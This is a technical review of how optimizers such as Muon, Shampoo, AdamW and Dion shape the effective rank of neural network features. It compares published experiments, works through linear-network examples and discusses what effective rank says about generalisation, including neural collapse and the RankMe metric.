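Jacobs and Burkholz trained DeiT-small, a small vision transformer, with Muon on ImageNet. They used total batch sizes from 256 to 6,144 and three learning rates, and smaller batches gave lower effective rank at each rate. The product of the query and key matrices determines how strongly image patches attend to each other, and its rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. They did only one training run per setting at the two largest batch sizes.

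The effect was much smaller in a 162-million-parameter language model based on Llama. Each run processed 3.2 billion tokens, and the figures are totals over the model's linear layers:

| Batch size | Total effective rank, fixed learning rate | Total effective rank, scaled learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 |

Quadrupling the batch size raised the total by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch size. Both increases exceed the variation between the three training runs, but are tiny.

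All of these ranks are computed from weights, not activations. The paper describes smaller batches as producing simpler representations, but its appendix applies the entropy formula to the unsquared singular values of each linear layer and adds up the results. The effect on features could be larger, smaller or absent, because feature rank also depends on each layer's inputs and on the nonlinearities.

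Fewer training steps may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the trend. At a fixed number of tokens, a batch of 1,024 allows a quarter as many steps as a batch of 256. Random initial weights have a high effective rank, so a model trained for fewer steps may keep a higher effective rank because its weights have moved less. The smaller increase under the scaled learning rate, which partly makes up for the missing steps, also fits this explanation. Runs with the same number of steps and different batch sizes would help separate the two explanations.

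### Weight decay and neural collapse

Comparisons between optimizers often change the form of weight decay too. Adam traditionally uses coupled decay, which adds the decay term to the gradient, while AdamW uses decoupled decay. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues found in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) that this difference affects the geometry of a classifier's final features.

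Neural collapse, the late clustering of features around their class means, is complete when every feature equals its class mean, the centred means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the rows of the final weight matrix point along them. This geometry fixes the effective rank. Let $K$ equally common classes have centred means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ of length $\ell$, with the same inner product $c$ between every pair. The centred means add up to zero, so

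$$0=\mu_k\cdot\sum_j\mu_j=\ell^2+(K-1)\,c,\qquad c=-\frac{\ell^2}{K-1}.$$

The matrix of all inner products between the means is therefore

$$\frac{\ell^2}{K-1}\big(K I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big).$$

The Gram matrix of the class means has one eigenvalue of 0, along $\mathbf 1$, and $K-1$ eigenvalues of $K\ell^2/(K-1)$. Since each feature equals its class mean, the feature covariance is $\frac1K\sum_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top$, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of the Gram matrix divided by $K$. They are all equal, so the entropy rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank are all $K-1$.

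**Why the form of decay matters.** For each training example, the error signals of the $K$ classes (the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label) add up to zero. A gradient step therefore doesn't change the sum of the rows of the final weight matrix, so under SGD only weight decay shrinks this sum toward zero. Complete collapse requires the sum to be zero, because the rows then point along class means that add up to zero.

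Adaptive optimizers rescale each gradient entry separately, so the entries no longer cancel. In the extreme case, the optimizer keeps only their signs. With ten classes, an example then gives one negative entry and nine positive ones, and the signs sum to 8. Zhao and colleagues proved, for a simplified model with fixed features, that decoupled decay then holds the row sum at a nonzero value. Coupled decay adds the weights to the gradient before the sign is taken, so large weights can flip an entry's sign. They proved that the row sum can then return to zero if the learning rate decays suitably.

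The main experiment accounted for 3,888 of about 3,900 training runs and covered two convolutional networks, three image datasets, six optimizers, and a grid of learning rates, momentum values and decay strengths. Collapse occurred only with weight decay, and among the adaptive optimizers only when that decay was coupled. In one network trained on images of clothing, the measure of variation within classes ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW, and the row-sum measure ended at 0.34 with Adam and 5.33 with AdamW.

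Another experiment gradually shifted weight decay from the decoupled to the coupled form while keeping the total fixed. The collapse measures improved steadily, but validation accuracy barely changed. Two SGD runs that differed only in momentum had clearly different degrees of collapse at almost the same training loss.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure effective rank, and their results don't show whether decoupled decay would raise or lower it. Leftover variation within classes raises the rank. For example, if nine equal directions hold 90% of the variance and the other 10% spreads evenly over 500 directions, the entropy rank is 18.6 and the participation ratio is 11.1. But the rank falls when the singular values of the class means are less even, as they were under AdamW.

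Some AdamW runs had nearly collapsed features even though the final weights had not collapsed. For each optimizer, Zhao and colleagues selected the run in which the final weights best matched the class means. The measure of within-class variation was 0.01 for AdamW and 0.04 for Adam, and the measure of equal angles was 0.14 for AdamW and 0.23 for Adam, but AdamW's row-sum measure had grown to 8.09. Feature rank depends on the first two measures and not on the row sum, so it may have been close to $K-1$ in the AdamW run.

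The study did not include Shampoo or Muon, but it suggests using the same form of weight decay for every optimizer when comparing them. Language models cannot reach the value $K-1$, because the vocabulary is far larger than the width of a layer and the class means cannot all be at equal angles.

### Avoiding wasted movement

Pascanu and colleagues note that a gradient treats each weight as if the others were fixed. If several weights can each reduce the loss, gradient descent changes all of them, overshoots, and must then correct. They call this wasteful movement and suggest that it pushes the features out of the subspace they need, so over time the features occupy more directions. The off-diagonal entries of a preconditioner describe how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. In an idealized setting, an optimizer that uses these entries would avoid the overshoot and keep its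 features in a smaller subspace.

Suppose that a model outputs $w_1+w_2$, the target is 1, and both weights start at 0. A gradient step of size 1 raises each weight by 1, which would be correct if only one weight moved, but together they make the output 2. A diagonal preconditioner built from the curvature of the loss leaves this step unchanged, because the curvature along each weight is already 1. A preconditioner that also includes the interaction between the weights raises each by a half, so the output is 1.

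The example also shows a gap in the argument. The overshoot lies along the same line, $(1,1)$, as the correct step, so it adds no new direction, and a smaller learning rate would remove it. More generally, gradient descent on a single linear layer with fixed inputs only changes the weights within the span of those inputs. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers change as the earlier layers learn, so overshooting might spread the features there. Pascanu and colleagues don't derive such an effect. They present the argument as an intuition, with a diagram, and report lower effective rank for Shampoo in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

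The intuition should also apply to Muon, which uses a non-diagonal preconditioner and is nearly the same as Shampoo without preconditioner history. But Ruan and colleagues and Stupariu and Manolache found higher effective rank under Muon than under Adam.

Sabanayagam and Lucey analyse K-FAC in linear networks. This optimizer approximates the curvature of the loss with two small matrices per layer, which makes it close to the ideal that Pascanu and colleagues have in mind. Without damping (a constant added to the curvature for stability), the growth equation for two layers becomes $d\theta/dt=\lambda-\theta$ in the units used above, so at any given time every direction has completed the same fraction of its target. In the two-direction example, the entropy rank would be close to its final value of 1.65 soon after the start, above gradient flow's 1.1. An ideal curvature correction therefore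 raises the rank during training but doesn't change its final value.

In directions that the task does not need, $\lambda=0$ and any variance left over from the random initial weights should disappear. Gradient flow gives $d\theta/dt=-\theta^2$, so a direction that starts at $\theta=0.01$ is still at 0.009 at $t=10$. Orthogonalized descent removes it by $t=0.2$, and K-FAC shrinks it exponentially.

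These leftover initial weights matter in a hidden layer of 100 units when the task needs only two directions. At $t=10$ the entropy rank is 4.7 under gradient flow and 1.65 under orthogonalized descent. Orthogonalized descent now has the more compact features, as Pascanu and colleagues would expect, but because it removes the initial weights faster, not because it overshoots less.

Several practical details could weaken this effect. Weight decay also removes leftover directions under gradient descent. Damping makes K-FAC as slow as gradient descent on weak directions. According to Rhee and colleagues, orthogonalized descent with a fixed step size $\eta$ keeps the weights jumping back and forth around the solution indefinitely. An unneeded direction could then keep a variance of up to about $\eta^2$ until the learning rate decays.

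**Where Shampoo fits.** Shampoo's accumulated history puts it between gradient descent and Muon. In the linear model of Sabanayagam and Lucey, its step along a direction with gradient $g$ is

$$\frac{g(t)}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\int_0^t g(u)^2\,du}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the constant that initializes its two small matrices. At first $\epsilon$ dominates and divides every direction by the same number, so Shampoo learns strong directions first, like gradient descent. Later the accumulated gradients dominate. Weak directions have accumulated less, so they get relatively larger steps and catch up. The same history makes directions that have already been active more persistent.

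Shampoo could therefore have a lower effective rank than Muon early in training, especially with a large $\epsilon$. This would not explain why its rank also fell below SGD's in the experiments of Pascanu and colleagues. That gap might come from initial variance that SGD had not yet removed. If this is right, repeating those runs with smaller initial weights should shrink the gap.

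## Comparing models trained with different optimizers

Changing the optimizer also changes which learning rate works, how fast the loss falls and when training should stop. Any of these can alter a network's effective rank. An experiment that aims to isolate the optimizer should therefore follow five rules:

1. Start every optimizer from the same initial weights and use the same batches in the same order.
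2. Tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer.
3. Compare the models at the same loss as well as after the same number of steps.
4. Train several seeds per optimizer.
5. Measure every model with the same formula, at the same layer and on the same inputs.

Tuning each optimizer separately matters because their best settings can differ widely. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) lists the settings selected by a search for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The learning rates for AdamW, Shampoo and Muon were 0.0019, 0.014 and 0.0192, and the weight decays were 0.316, 0.1 and 0.056, respectively. If all three had shared one setting, at least two would have trained below their best, and their spectra might have reflected the poor setting more than the optimizer.

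Effective rank changes during training, so a gap after equal steps may only mean that one model is further along. Comparing models at the same held-out loss avoids this problem but takes more work. One way is to save checkpoints often and use the first from each run that reaches a target loss. This takes little extra compute, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved while the learning rate is still high, whereas a final checkpoint is saved after the schedule has lowered it. Another way is to train runs of different lengths and compare those that finish at the same loss. Repeating either procedure for several target losses gives a curve of effective rank against loss for each optimizer. A gap between these curves can't be explained by one optimizer reducing the loss faster.

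The comparison at equal steps is still worth reporting, because it describes the models that a fixed training budget produces.

### Shampoo on shuffled digits

Pascanu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on three tasks in sequence. Each task used the MNIST images of handwritten digits with the same labels but with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order, so the network had to relearn how to classify the digits. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from identical initial weights, tuned each optimizer separately, and repeated the experiment with 10 seeds.

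At the end of the sequence, the Shampoo networks had the highest average test accuracy over the three tasks. Training on each task had stopped when the test error was lowest, so Pascanu and colleagues attribute the advantage to better retention of the earlier tasks. They also plotted the spectrum of the features' covariance for the network with 100 hidden units, and the spectrum for Shampoo had the fewest significant eigenvalues.

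This experiment follows most of the protocol but leaves the size of the effect unclear. The main text gives no value for the effective rank, no formula and no cutoff for a "significant" eigenvalue. The cutoff matters because, unlike the formulas for effective rank, a count of eigenvalues above a fixed value depends on the overall scale of the activations. The main text also doesn't specify which of the three tasks supplied the inputs for the spectrum.

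The stopping rule also complicates the comparison, because training with each optimizer stopped at its own best test error, and the three models may differ in test error or training loss at that point. Using the test set to choose the stopping point also makes every optimizer's accuracy look slightly better than it would on new images.

In another experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained a two-layer network for one epoch on each pair of digits in turn, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the final network was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. The features of different classes also pointed in more similar directions under Adam than under Shampoo, as measured by cosine similarity.

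If the cosines come from uncentred features, this result is evidence against Shampoo lowering effective rank. Suppose $K$ class means have equal length and every pair has cosine similarity $c$. Their matrix of inner products then has one eigenvalue proportional to $1+(K-1)c$ and $K-1$ eigenvalues proportional to $1-c$. For ten classes, the uncentred entropy rank falls as the classes become more similar, from 5.3 at $c=0.5$ to 1.6 at $c=0.9$. After subtracting the overall mean, the rank is 9 in both cases, so the centred rank doesn't depend on the cosine in this idealized example.

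Shampoo could therefore have had a lower centred rank than Adam but a higher uncentred rank. Pascanu and colleagues ran both experiments to illustrate an argument, and used far smaller networks than the Muon studies did.

### Muon on images and text

Ruan and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S, for 300 epochs on ImageNet, and GPT-2-style language models on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They trained with every optimizer for the same number of epochs or tokens and tuned the learning rate for each. For the vision transformer, they also tuned the weight decay. The main results average three seeds, but GPT-2 Medium, with 354 million parameters, was trained with only one.

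| Model | Optimizer | Mean entropy rank | Top-10 energy | Result on corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Adam | 1.86 | 96.4% | 54.1% accuracy |
| ViT-S | SGD | 3.39 | 92.0% | 49.2% accuracy |
| ViT-S | Muon | 6.88 | 89.0% | 55.8% accuracy |
| GPT-2 | Adam | 11.12 | 86.3% | perplexity 39.7 |
| GPT-2 | Muon | 16.00 | 82.7% | perplexity 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Adam | 28.34 | 74.5% | perplexity 33.6 |
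| GPT-2 Medium | Muon | 29.67 | 73.3% | perplexity 31.9 |

"Adam" here is AdamW in the vision experiments. The corruptions were blur, noise and similar damage for images, and typing errors for text.

Muon has the highest mean effective rank in all three models, though SGD is higher in layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S. The ViT-S ranks were computed from class averages that apparently were not mean-centred. In the language models, Muon's lead shrinks from 44% in GPT-2 to 5% in GPT-2 Medium, but the larger model was trained with only one seed, so it is hard to know whether the lead shrinks with model size.

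Differences in rank don't closely match differences in performance. Muon's advantage on corrupted text was about 5% in both language models, although its advantage in rank was nine times as large in one as in the other. The ViT-S trained with SGD had a higher rank than the one trained with Adam but was five percentage points less accurate on corrupted images.

The transfer results also favour Muon, by varying amounts. Ruan and colleagues froze the ViT-S features and trained a linear classifier on four other image datasets, and Muon's features gave the best accuracy on all four. Muon led Adam by 1.4 points on flower species, where results varied little between seeds. The lead was 1.7 points on car models, where Adam's standard deviation was 2.0, and only 0.2 points on satellite images. When they fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions, the models pretrained with Muon had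 lower perplexity on each.

All of these models were matched on training budget rather than loss. Muon usually reaches a lower loss within a fixed budget, so the gap in rank may partly reflect how far each model's training had progressed.

**A theorem at matched loss.** Ruan and colleagues address this concern with a proof about a much simpler model. Its classes form $m$ groups of $n$, such as the dog breeds in the group "dog". The input for each class has value $a$ in a coordinate shared by its group and $b$ in a coordinate of its own, with $0<a\le b$. A single weight matrix, initialized at zero, maps these inputs to class scores. The theorem's "features" are these scores after centring, not the activations of a hidden layer.

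The theorem also assumes equally common classes, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no momentum. Adam then reduces to the sign of each gradient entry, and Muon to the orthogonalized gradient. Under each optimizer, the matrix of class scores has only two distinct nonzero singular values: $u$ for the $m(n-1)$ directions that separate classes within a group, and $v$ for the $m-1$ directions that separate the groups. The effective rank depends only on their ratio $\rho=v/u$, and it falls as $\rho$ rises above 1. The ratios are

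$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With ten groups of ten classes and $a=b=1$, the ratio is 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. Each of the nine directions between groups has 11 times the variance of a direction within a group under Muon, and 121 times under Adam. The entropy rank is 54 for Muon and 14 for Adam, out of a possible 99. Both ratios stay fixed throughout training, so Muon has the higher entropy rank at every loss.

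Gradient descent's ratio also starts at 11 in this example, but it changes over time. It provably stays above Muon's at least until the loss has fallen from its initial 4.6 to about 0.0001.

The advantage comes entirely from the group structure. If $a=0$, the ratio is 1 for all three optimizers and their ranks are equal. To support the assumption, Ruan and colleagues show that similarities between input embeddings in their trained models form blocks, as groups of related classes would. This makes the setting plausible but doesn't show whether deep hidden layers behave like the class scores of a linear classifier. A direct test would compare the trained transformers at equal loss.

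### How rank grows with width

Jha and Reagen come closest to such a test. They trained 160-million-parameter language models and varied the width $D$ of the feed-forward layers from 768 to 6,144 units. For each optimizer they fitted a power law to the effective rank after the nonlinearity:

$$R(D)\propto D^{\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$, doubling the width doubles the effective rank. If $\beta=0.44$, doubling the width raises it by only 36%.

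Besides AdamW and Muon, the study included Dion, an optimizer that orthogonalizes a low-rank approximation of the update. Dion with a rank fraction of 1/2 keeps half of the possible directions in each step, and with 1/16 it keeps a sixteenth. The table gives the exponent of the participation ratio, followed by that of the entropy rank, for three groups of tokens that each make up about a third of the text:

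| Optimizer | Frequent tokens | Middle tokens | Rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.62 |
| Muon | 0.59 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Dion, rank fraction 1/2 | 0.52 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.95 |
| Dion, rank fraction 1/16 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.68 | 0.40 / 0.72 |

The optimizers differ most for middle and rare tokens. Orthogonalization alone doesn't explain Muon's exponents. Dion with a rank fraction of 1/16 also orthogonalizes, but its participation ratio for rare tokens grows no faster than AdamW's. The number of directions in each update seems to matter as well.

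Some of the exponents are rough estimates. A power law explained only 36% of the variation in AdamW's participation ratio for middle tokens, and 54% of the variation in Muon's participation ratio for frequent tokens. Fits to individual layers can also differ from fits to the average over layers. Under Muon, the participation ratio's exponent for rare tokens was 0.75 in the median layer and 1.02 for the average over layers. For frequent tokens, it was 0.65 and 0.59, respectively.

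An exponent also describes growth, not the rank itself, so an optimizer could have a high exponent and a low rank at every width in the study. Jha and Reagen give the ranks themselves for a 350-million-parameter model with feed-forward layers of 4,096 units. These are medians over the layers:

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Participation ratio before the nonlinearity | After the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
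| AdamW | 28.35 | 28 | 547 |
| Dion, rank fraction 1/16 | 24.92 | 85 | 799 |
| Dion, rank fraction 1/2 | 23.27 | 148 | 989 |
| Muon | 22.97 | 165 | 864 |
| NorMuon | 22.80 | 177 | 811 |

Muon's participation ratio was nearly six times AdamW's before the nonlinearity, but only 1.6 times after it. NorMuon, a variant of Muon that also normalizes the update for each unit, ranked first before the nonlinearity and third after it. Two groups that recorded activations on opposite sides of the nonlinearity could therefore disagree about which optimizer gives the richest features.

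The models fall in the same order by participation ratio before the nonlinearity as they do by perplexity. This could be because the optimizer changes the rank directly, or because better-trained models have higher rank regardless of optimizer. Separating these explanations requires comparing models with equal perplexity.

**AdamW and Dion at equal perplexity.** To match the loss, Jha and Reagen trained the smaller models with AdamW for 12,000 steps, twice the usual 6,000, and compared them with models trained for the usual number of steps using Dion with a rank fraction of 1/16. The two models' perplexities differed by less than 1 at all eight widths. The exponent of the participation ratio over all tokens was 0.50 for Dion and 0.03 for AdamW.

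The exponent of 0.03 doesn't mean that the rank was the same at every width. AdamW's participation ratios no longer followed a power law, because the wider networks had lost rank late in training. The table shows the participation ratio for rare tokens during the long AdamW run:

| Feed-forward width | 2,000 steps | 4,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 12,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 184 | 196 | 207 | 179 |
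| 1,536 | 239 | 265 | 277 | 185 |
| 3,072 | 341 | 416 | 404 | 365 |
| 6,144 | 278 | 394 | 228 | 246 |

In the widest network, the participation ratio fell by 42% between steps 4,000 and 8,000. Even so, training longer lowered the final perplexity at every width. The widest network would have ranked second of the four in a comparison at 4,000 steps and third at 8,000.

This test shows that two optimizers can reach the same loss with different spectra, but it doesn't compare AdamW with Muon. AdamW's best perplexity after 12,000 steps was 28.29, and Muon's after 6,000 was 26.15. The AdamW models also processed twice as many tokens as the Dion models, so part of the difference could come from longer training.

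The tuning was lighter than the protocol requires. Each optimizer had one main setting, with the same weight decay of 0.01. In a sweep over three learning rates each for AdamW and Muon, a clear gap remained between their exponents for rare tokens, with AdamW's highest at 0.44 and Muon's lowest at 0.80. In the Muon and Dion runs, a different optimizer, Lion, trained the embeddings and the output layer, so switching from AdamW changed more than how the hidden matrices were trained.

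Architecture can also change the comparison. Halving the number of attention heads while keeping the parameter count fixed raised the exponent for rare tokens by 0.37 under Muon and barely changed it under NorMuon. Before this change, NorMuon had the highest exponent in five of the six combinations of token group and formula. Afterward, Muon had the highest in all six.

### Newer work with Shampoo and SOAP

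The Muon studies leave out Shampoo, and Pascanu and colleagues leave out Muon. Several papers from 2026 compare Muon with Shampoo or its variant SOAP, but they report loss, not feature spectra.

In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, Shampoo reached a validation loss of 3.379 on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, slightly worse than AdamW, and SOAP reached 3.305. In the comparison by Eschenhagen and colleagues, Shampoo beat both AdamW and Muon, but that study used a Shampoo exponent of $-1/2$, while the first used $-1/4$. The name "Shampoo" is therefore ambiguous without the exponent, which the main text of Pascanu and colleagues doesn't specify.

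At a much larger scale, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared SOAP with Muon on a 30-billion-parameter architecture and found that SOAP had a slightly lower loss for most of the run. Because the losses were so close, the two models' features could be compared at nearly matched loss without any extra training.

### Why Shampoo and Muon point in opposite directions

There appears to be no published experiment that trains networks with both Shampoo and Muon and measures their features. The results conflict only if one expects the two optimizers to affect features in the same way, as their similar update rules suggest. The studies also differ in nearly everything else:

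| | Pascanu and colleagues, shuffled digits | Ruan and colleagues | Jha and Reagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Shampoo below SGD and AdamW | Muon above Adam | Muon above AdamW |
| Network | One hidden layer, 100 units | Transformers, 22 to 354 million parameters | Transformers, 160 and 350 million parameters |
| End of training | Best test error on each task | Equal epochs or tokens | Equal steps, plus longer AdamW runs |
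| Formula | None given | Entropy rank, top-10 energy | Entropy rank, participation ratio |
| Mean subtracted | Implied by "covariance" | No step given | Yes |
| Seeds | 10 | 3, or 1 for GPT-2 Medium | 1 |

The choice of formula is unlikely to explain the Muon results. Muon gave a higher effective rank than Adam by the entropy rank on squared singular values and by the participation ratio. Stupariu and Manolache found the same order on their 3D-shape networks with the stable rank and with the entropy rank on unsquared singular values. They tuned each optimizer separately but didn't compare the optimizers at the same loss. In the network with the clearest gap in rank, Muon's accuracy was 82.1% and Adam's was 76.9%.

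The Shampoo result is harder to assess because the evidence for it is a plot. If Shampoo's leading directions hold a larger share of the variance at every cutoff $k$, then Shampoo has the lower rank by every formula in the Rényi family. One could check this from the eigenvalues.

Muon also ranked above AdamW in the centred measurements of Jha and Reagen, so centring can't explain the whole Muon effect. It may explain much of the gap in ViT-S.

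It may also remove part of the apparent conflict. The cosine similarities in the class-pair experiment and the ViT-S ranks both measure how alike the features of different classes are, probably without centring. If all 1,000 ImageNet class averages had the same pairwise cosine, entropy ranks of 1.86, 3.39 and 6.88 would correspond to cosines of about 0.94 for Adam, 0.88 for SGD and 0.79 for Muon. These cosines are only rough, because real class averages are less regular and the published ranks are averages over layers. But the Shampoo and Muon results agree on this measure, because both optimizers made the features of different classes less alike than Adam did.

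**Stopping rule.** The long AdamW runs show that a network's rank can fall by two fifths as training continues, so stopping at the best test error could order the optimizers differently than stopping after a fixed budget. No study has measured the same networks under both rules. The data would be easy to collect, since each run only has to save its spectrum at regular intervals.

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between optimizers shrinks as models grow. Ruan and colleagues measured block outputs and found that the gap between Muon and Adam nearly vanished from GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium. Jha and Reagen measured feed-forward layers and found that a large gap in the exponents persisted from 160 to 350 million parameters. Neither study included networks as small as those trained on MNIST.

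*Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) suggests that Muon may have little effect on effective rank in some small networks. In four-layer networks trained with ordinary backpropagation, Muon raised the gradient's effective rank by 5% to 16% compared with AdamW, and most of these increases were not statistically significant. With feedback alignment, a method that sends error signals backwards through fixed random matrices, the increase was 28% to 154%. These results are for gradients, so they are only indirect evidence about the rank of learned features.

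**Task.** The task alone could reverse the order, even for one pair of optimizers. The two-layer linear network from the discussion of learning order makes this easy to check. Take 100 hidden directions that all start with a strength of 0.01, and measure the entropy rank when the loss has fallen to about 2.4% of its starting value:

| Strengths that the task requires | Gradient flow | Orthogonalized descent |
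|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 in two directions, 0 in the other 98 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 in five directions, 0.2 in the other 95 | 15 | 48 |

The first task doesn't need most of the hidden layer. As before, orthogonalized descent has the lower rank because it removes the leftover initial variance faster. The second task needs many weak directions. At this point, orthogonalized descent has learned them and gradient flow has not, so orthogonalized descent has the higher rank.

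Shuffled MNIST plausibly resembles the first task, because it has only ten classes. A language model that must distinguish tens of thousands of tokens is closer to the second. On this account, Shampoo and Muon could change a network in much the same way, and the effect on its rank would depend on how many directions the task needs. This hypothesis fits both sets of results, but real networks are nonlinear, their gradients are noisy, and weight decay also removes unneeded variance.

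Shampoo and Muon use past gradients differently. For example, if the accumulated squared gradient along some direction is 100 and the current momentum has a singular value of 1 there, the two factors in the form of Shampoo given in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) each multiply the step by $100^{-1/4}$. Shampoo's step is therefore 0.1, while Muon's is 1.

This probably makes Shampoo less like Muon, but it doesn't easily explain a rank below AdamW's. The Shampoo-type updates that Frans and colleagues measured were still closer to Muon's than to Adam's. Dion is a rough guide to how an intermediate optimizer behaves. Its rank fell toward AdamW's as its updates lost directions, but in the 350-million-parameter model it stayed above AdamW's even at a rank fraction of 1/16. If Shampoo behaved similarly, its rank in a language model would lie between AdamW's and Muon's.

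The existing evidence therefore largely rules out the formula and centring as explanations of the Muon results. It can't separate the effects of task, scale, stopping rule and accumulated history, because all four changed together between the studies. The task seems the most likely explanation of the four, since it can produce both orders without any difference between Shampoo and Muon.

Adding Muon to the shuffled-digit experiment would be the most informative next step. The network has only about 80,000 parameters, so ten seeds per optimizer would take very little compute. If Muon also gave a lower centred rank than AdamW at equal loss, the digits or the small network would explain the reversal. If Muon's rank were higher than AdamW's and Shampoo's were lower, the cause would have to be a difference between the Muon and Shampoo update rules. Researchers could then use Shampoo with an exponent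 of $-1/4$ and gradually shorten its memory. With no memory of earlier batches, Shampoo takes the same step as Muon without momentum, so the rank should move from Shampoo's value toward Muon's if accumulated history is the cause.

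## Judging what effective rank says about generalisation

Even if Muon clearly raised effective rank and Shampoo lowered it, we still wouldn't know which network generalises better. Researchers read a low rank as a good sign in some settings and as a warning in others. They also use "generalisation" for different kinds of performance. In-distribution accuracy is performance on new inputs of the kind the network trained on. Transfer is performance on a new task, which researchers often measure with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features. Performance under distribution shift is performance on the original task when the inputs change, such as when familiar objects appear against unusual backgrounds.

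### Low rank as a sign of learned structure

Large networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they usually generalise. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi et al., 2021) proposes, as part of the explanation, that deeper networks tend towards features of lower effective rank. The paper trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on the same regression problem until each fitted the training data, then measured an entropy rank on test inputs. Deeper networks had lower rank, and those with 4 or 8 layers had the lowest error on held-out data. Huh and colleagues also added extra linear layers to image classifiers, which adds depth without letting the network represent any new function, and accuracy improved on CIFAR and ImageNet.

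The deepest networks did not perform best, so a lower rank helps only up to a point. In another experiment, the networks had to learn linear functions of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted all of them, but the training loss of deep networks grew with the rank of the function. Huh and colleagues tried many settings but could not rule out that a better optimizer would remove this difference.

Theory supports the idea that a network should match the rank of its task. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves that weight decay biases very deep networks towards low-rank functions, and predicts that at a suitable depth the learned function has about the same rank as the true one. But a network can also reach a low rank for reasons unrelated to quality. In the simplified models of *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), training often ended at a low-rank solution even though the solution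 with full neural collapse separated the classes by a larger margin.

Dragutinović and colleagues designed a routing task in which the right rank is known. Inputs come from seven domains, standing in for text, images and sound. Each domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four perpendicular vectors, and the network must map each number to a fixed output vector, the same in every domain. Each input domain has its own linear encoder and each output domain its own linear decoder, but all of them share one $64\times64$ hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains, because inputs from domain $j$ appear only with outputs in domains $j$ and $j+1$.

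The network can solve the 14 trained pairs in very different ways. If all encoders map the number 3 to the same hidden vector, four directions are enough and every decoder works with every encoder. If each input domain keeps four private directions, the hidden layer uses $7\times4=28$ directions. The trained pairs still work, but the other 35 fail because their decoders were never trained to use that input domain's directions.

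SGD and orthogonalized descent both reached essentially zero training loss. The network trained with SGD had a hidden layer with an effective rank of about 4 and was correct on unseen pairs. The network trained with orthogonalized descent had a much higher effective rank and failed on them.

In the shared solution, the gradients from all the training pairs push the same hidden directions and add up, so SGD learns these directions first. Orthogonalization removes this advantage.

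The rank is measured on the hidden weight matrix, not on a feature covariance. The features SGD learns must be low-dimensional too, because the network is linear, but the rank of the features learned by orthogonalized descent is uncertain.

Dragutinović and colleagues then tested full Muon on a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. The model trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and was tested on steps of −2. SGD succeeded, while Muon, Adam and AdamW failed. However, SGD also failed after any one of three changes that make the model more like a real language model: cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation, or added feed-forward layers. The advantage of the simpler solution may therefore not carry over to large models.

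### Low rank as a sign of collapse

In self-supervised learning, a network learns features without labels. One common approach trains it to give similar features to altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. It could do this by giving every image identical features. Training methods include terms that prevent this complete collapse, but the features may still vary along only a few directions, a problem called dimensional collapse.

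The training loss is a poor guide to whether this has happened. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing between training runs without labels, by comparing the entropy rank of their features. It computes this rank from the unsquared singular values of the uncentred features.

The argument for it starts from a limit on linear probes. Let $\tilde Y$ be the matrix of labels after centring, with one column per class, and let $\tilde Z$ be the centred features, with ordinary rank $R$. A probe's predictions $\tilde ZW$ cannot have a higher rank than the features, so

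$$\min_W \|\tilde Y-\tilde ZW\|_F^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{r>R}\sigma_r(\tilde Y)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_r(\tilde Y)$ are the singular values of the labels. For ten equally common classes, nine of these are equal and the rest are zero. Features of rank 3 therefore leave at least six ninths of the label variance unexplained.

This bound limits squared error, not accuracy. If ten classes each form a tight cluster around a circle, a linear classifier can separate them perfectly using features of rank 2. The bound also applies to ordinary rank, so extending it to effective rank relies on experiments.

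Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five self-supervised methods, all with the ResNet-50 architecture, for 100 epochs on ImageNet. They computed RankMe from 25,600 images and tested the models on 11 datasets. In nine searches, each varying one setting such as the learning rate, they picked the run with the highest RankMe. Its probe accuracy on ImageNet was on average 0.3 points below that of the best run, and at most 1.3 points below. Finding the best run requires labels. On the other datasets, the runs chosen with RankMe did about as well as those chosen with ImageNet labels.

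The RankMe paper says the metric should only be used to compare runs of the same method, because rank is not the only factor in performance. A high rank did not guarantee good results. On a dataset of car models, the best run of one method did not have the highest rank.

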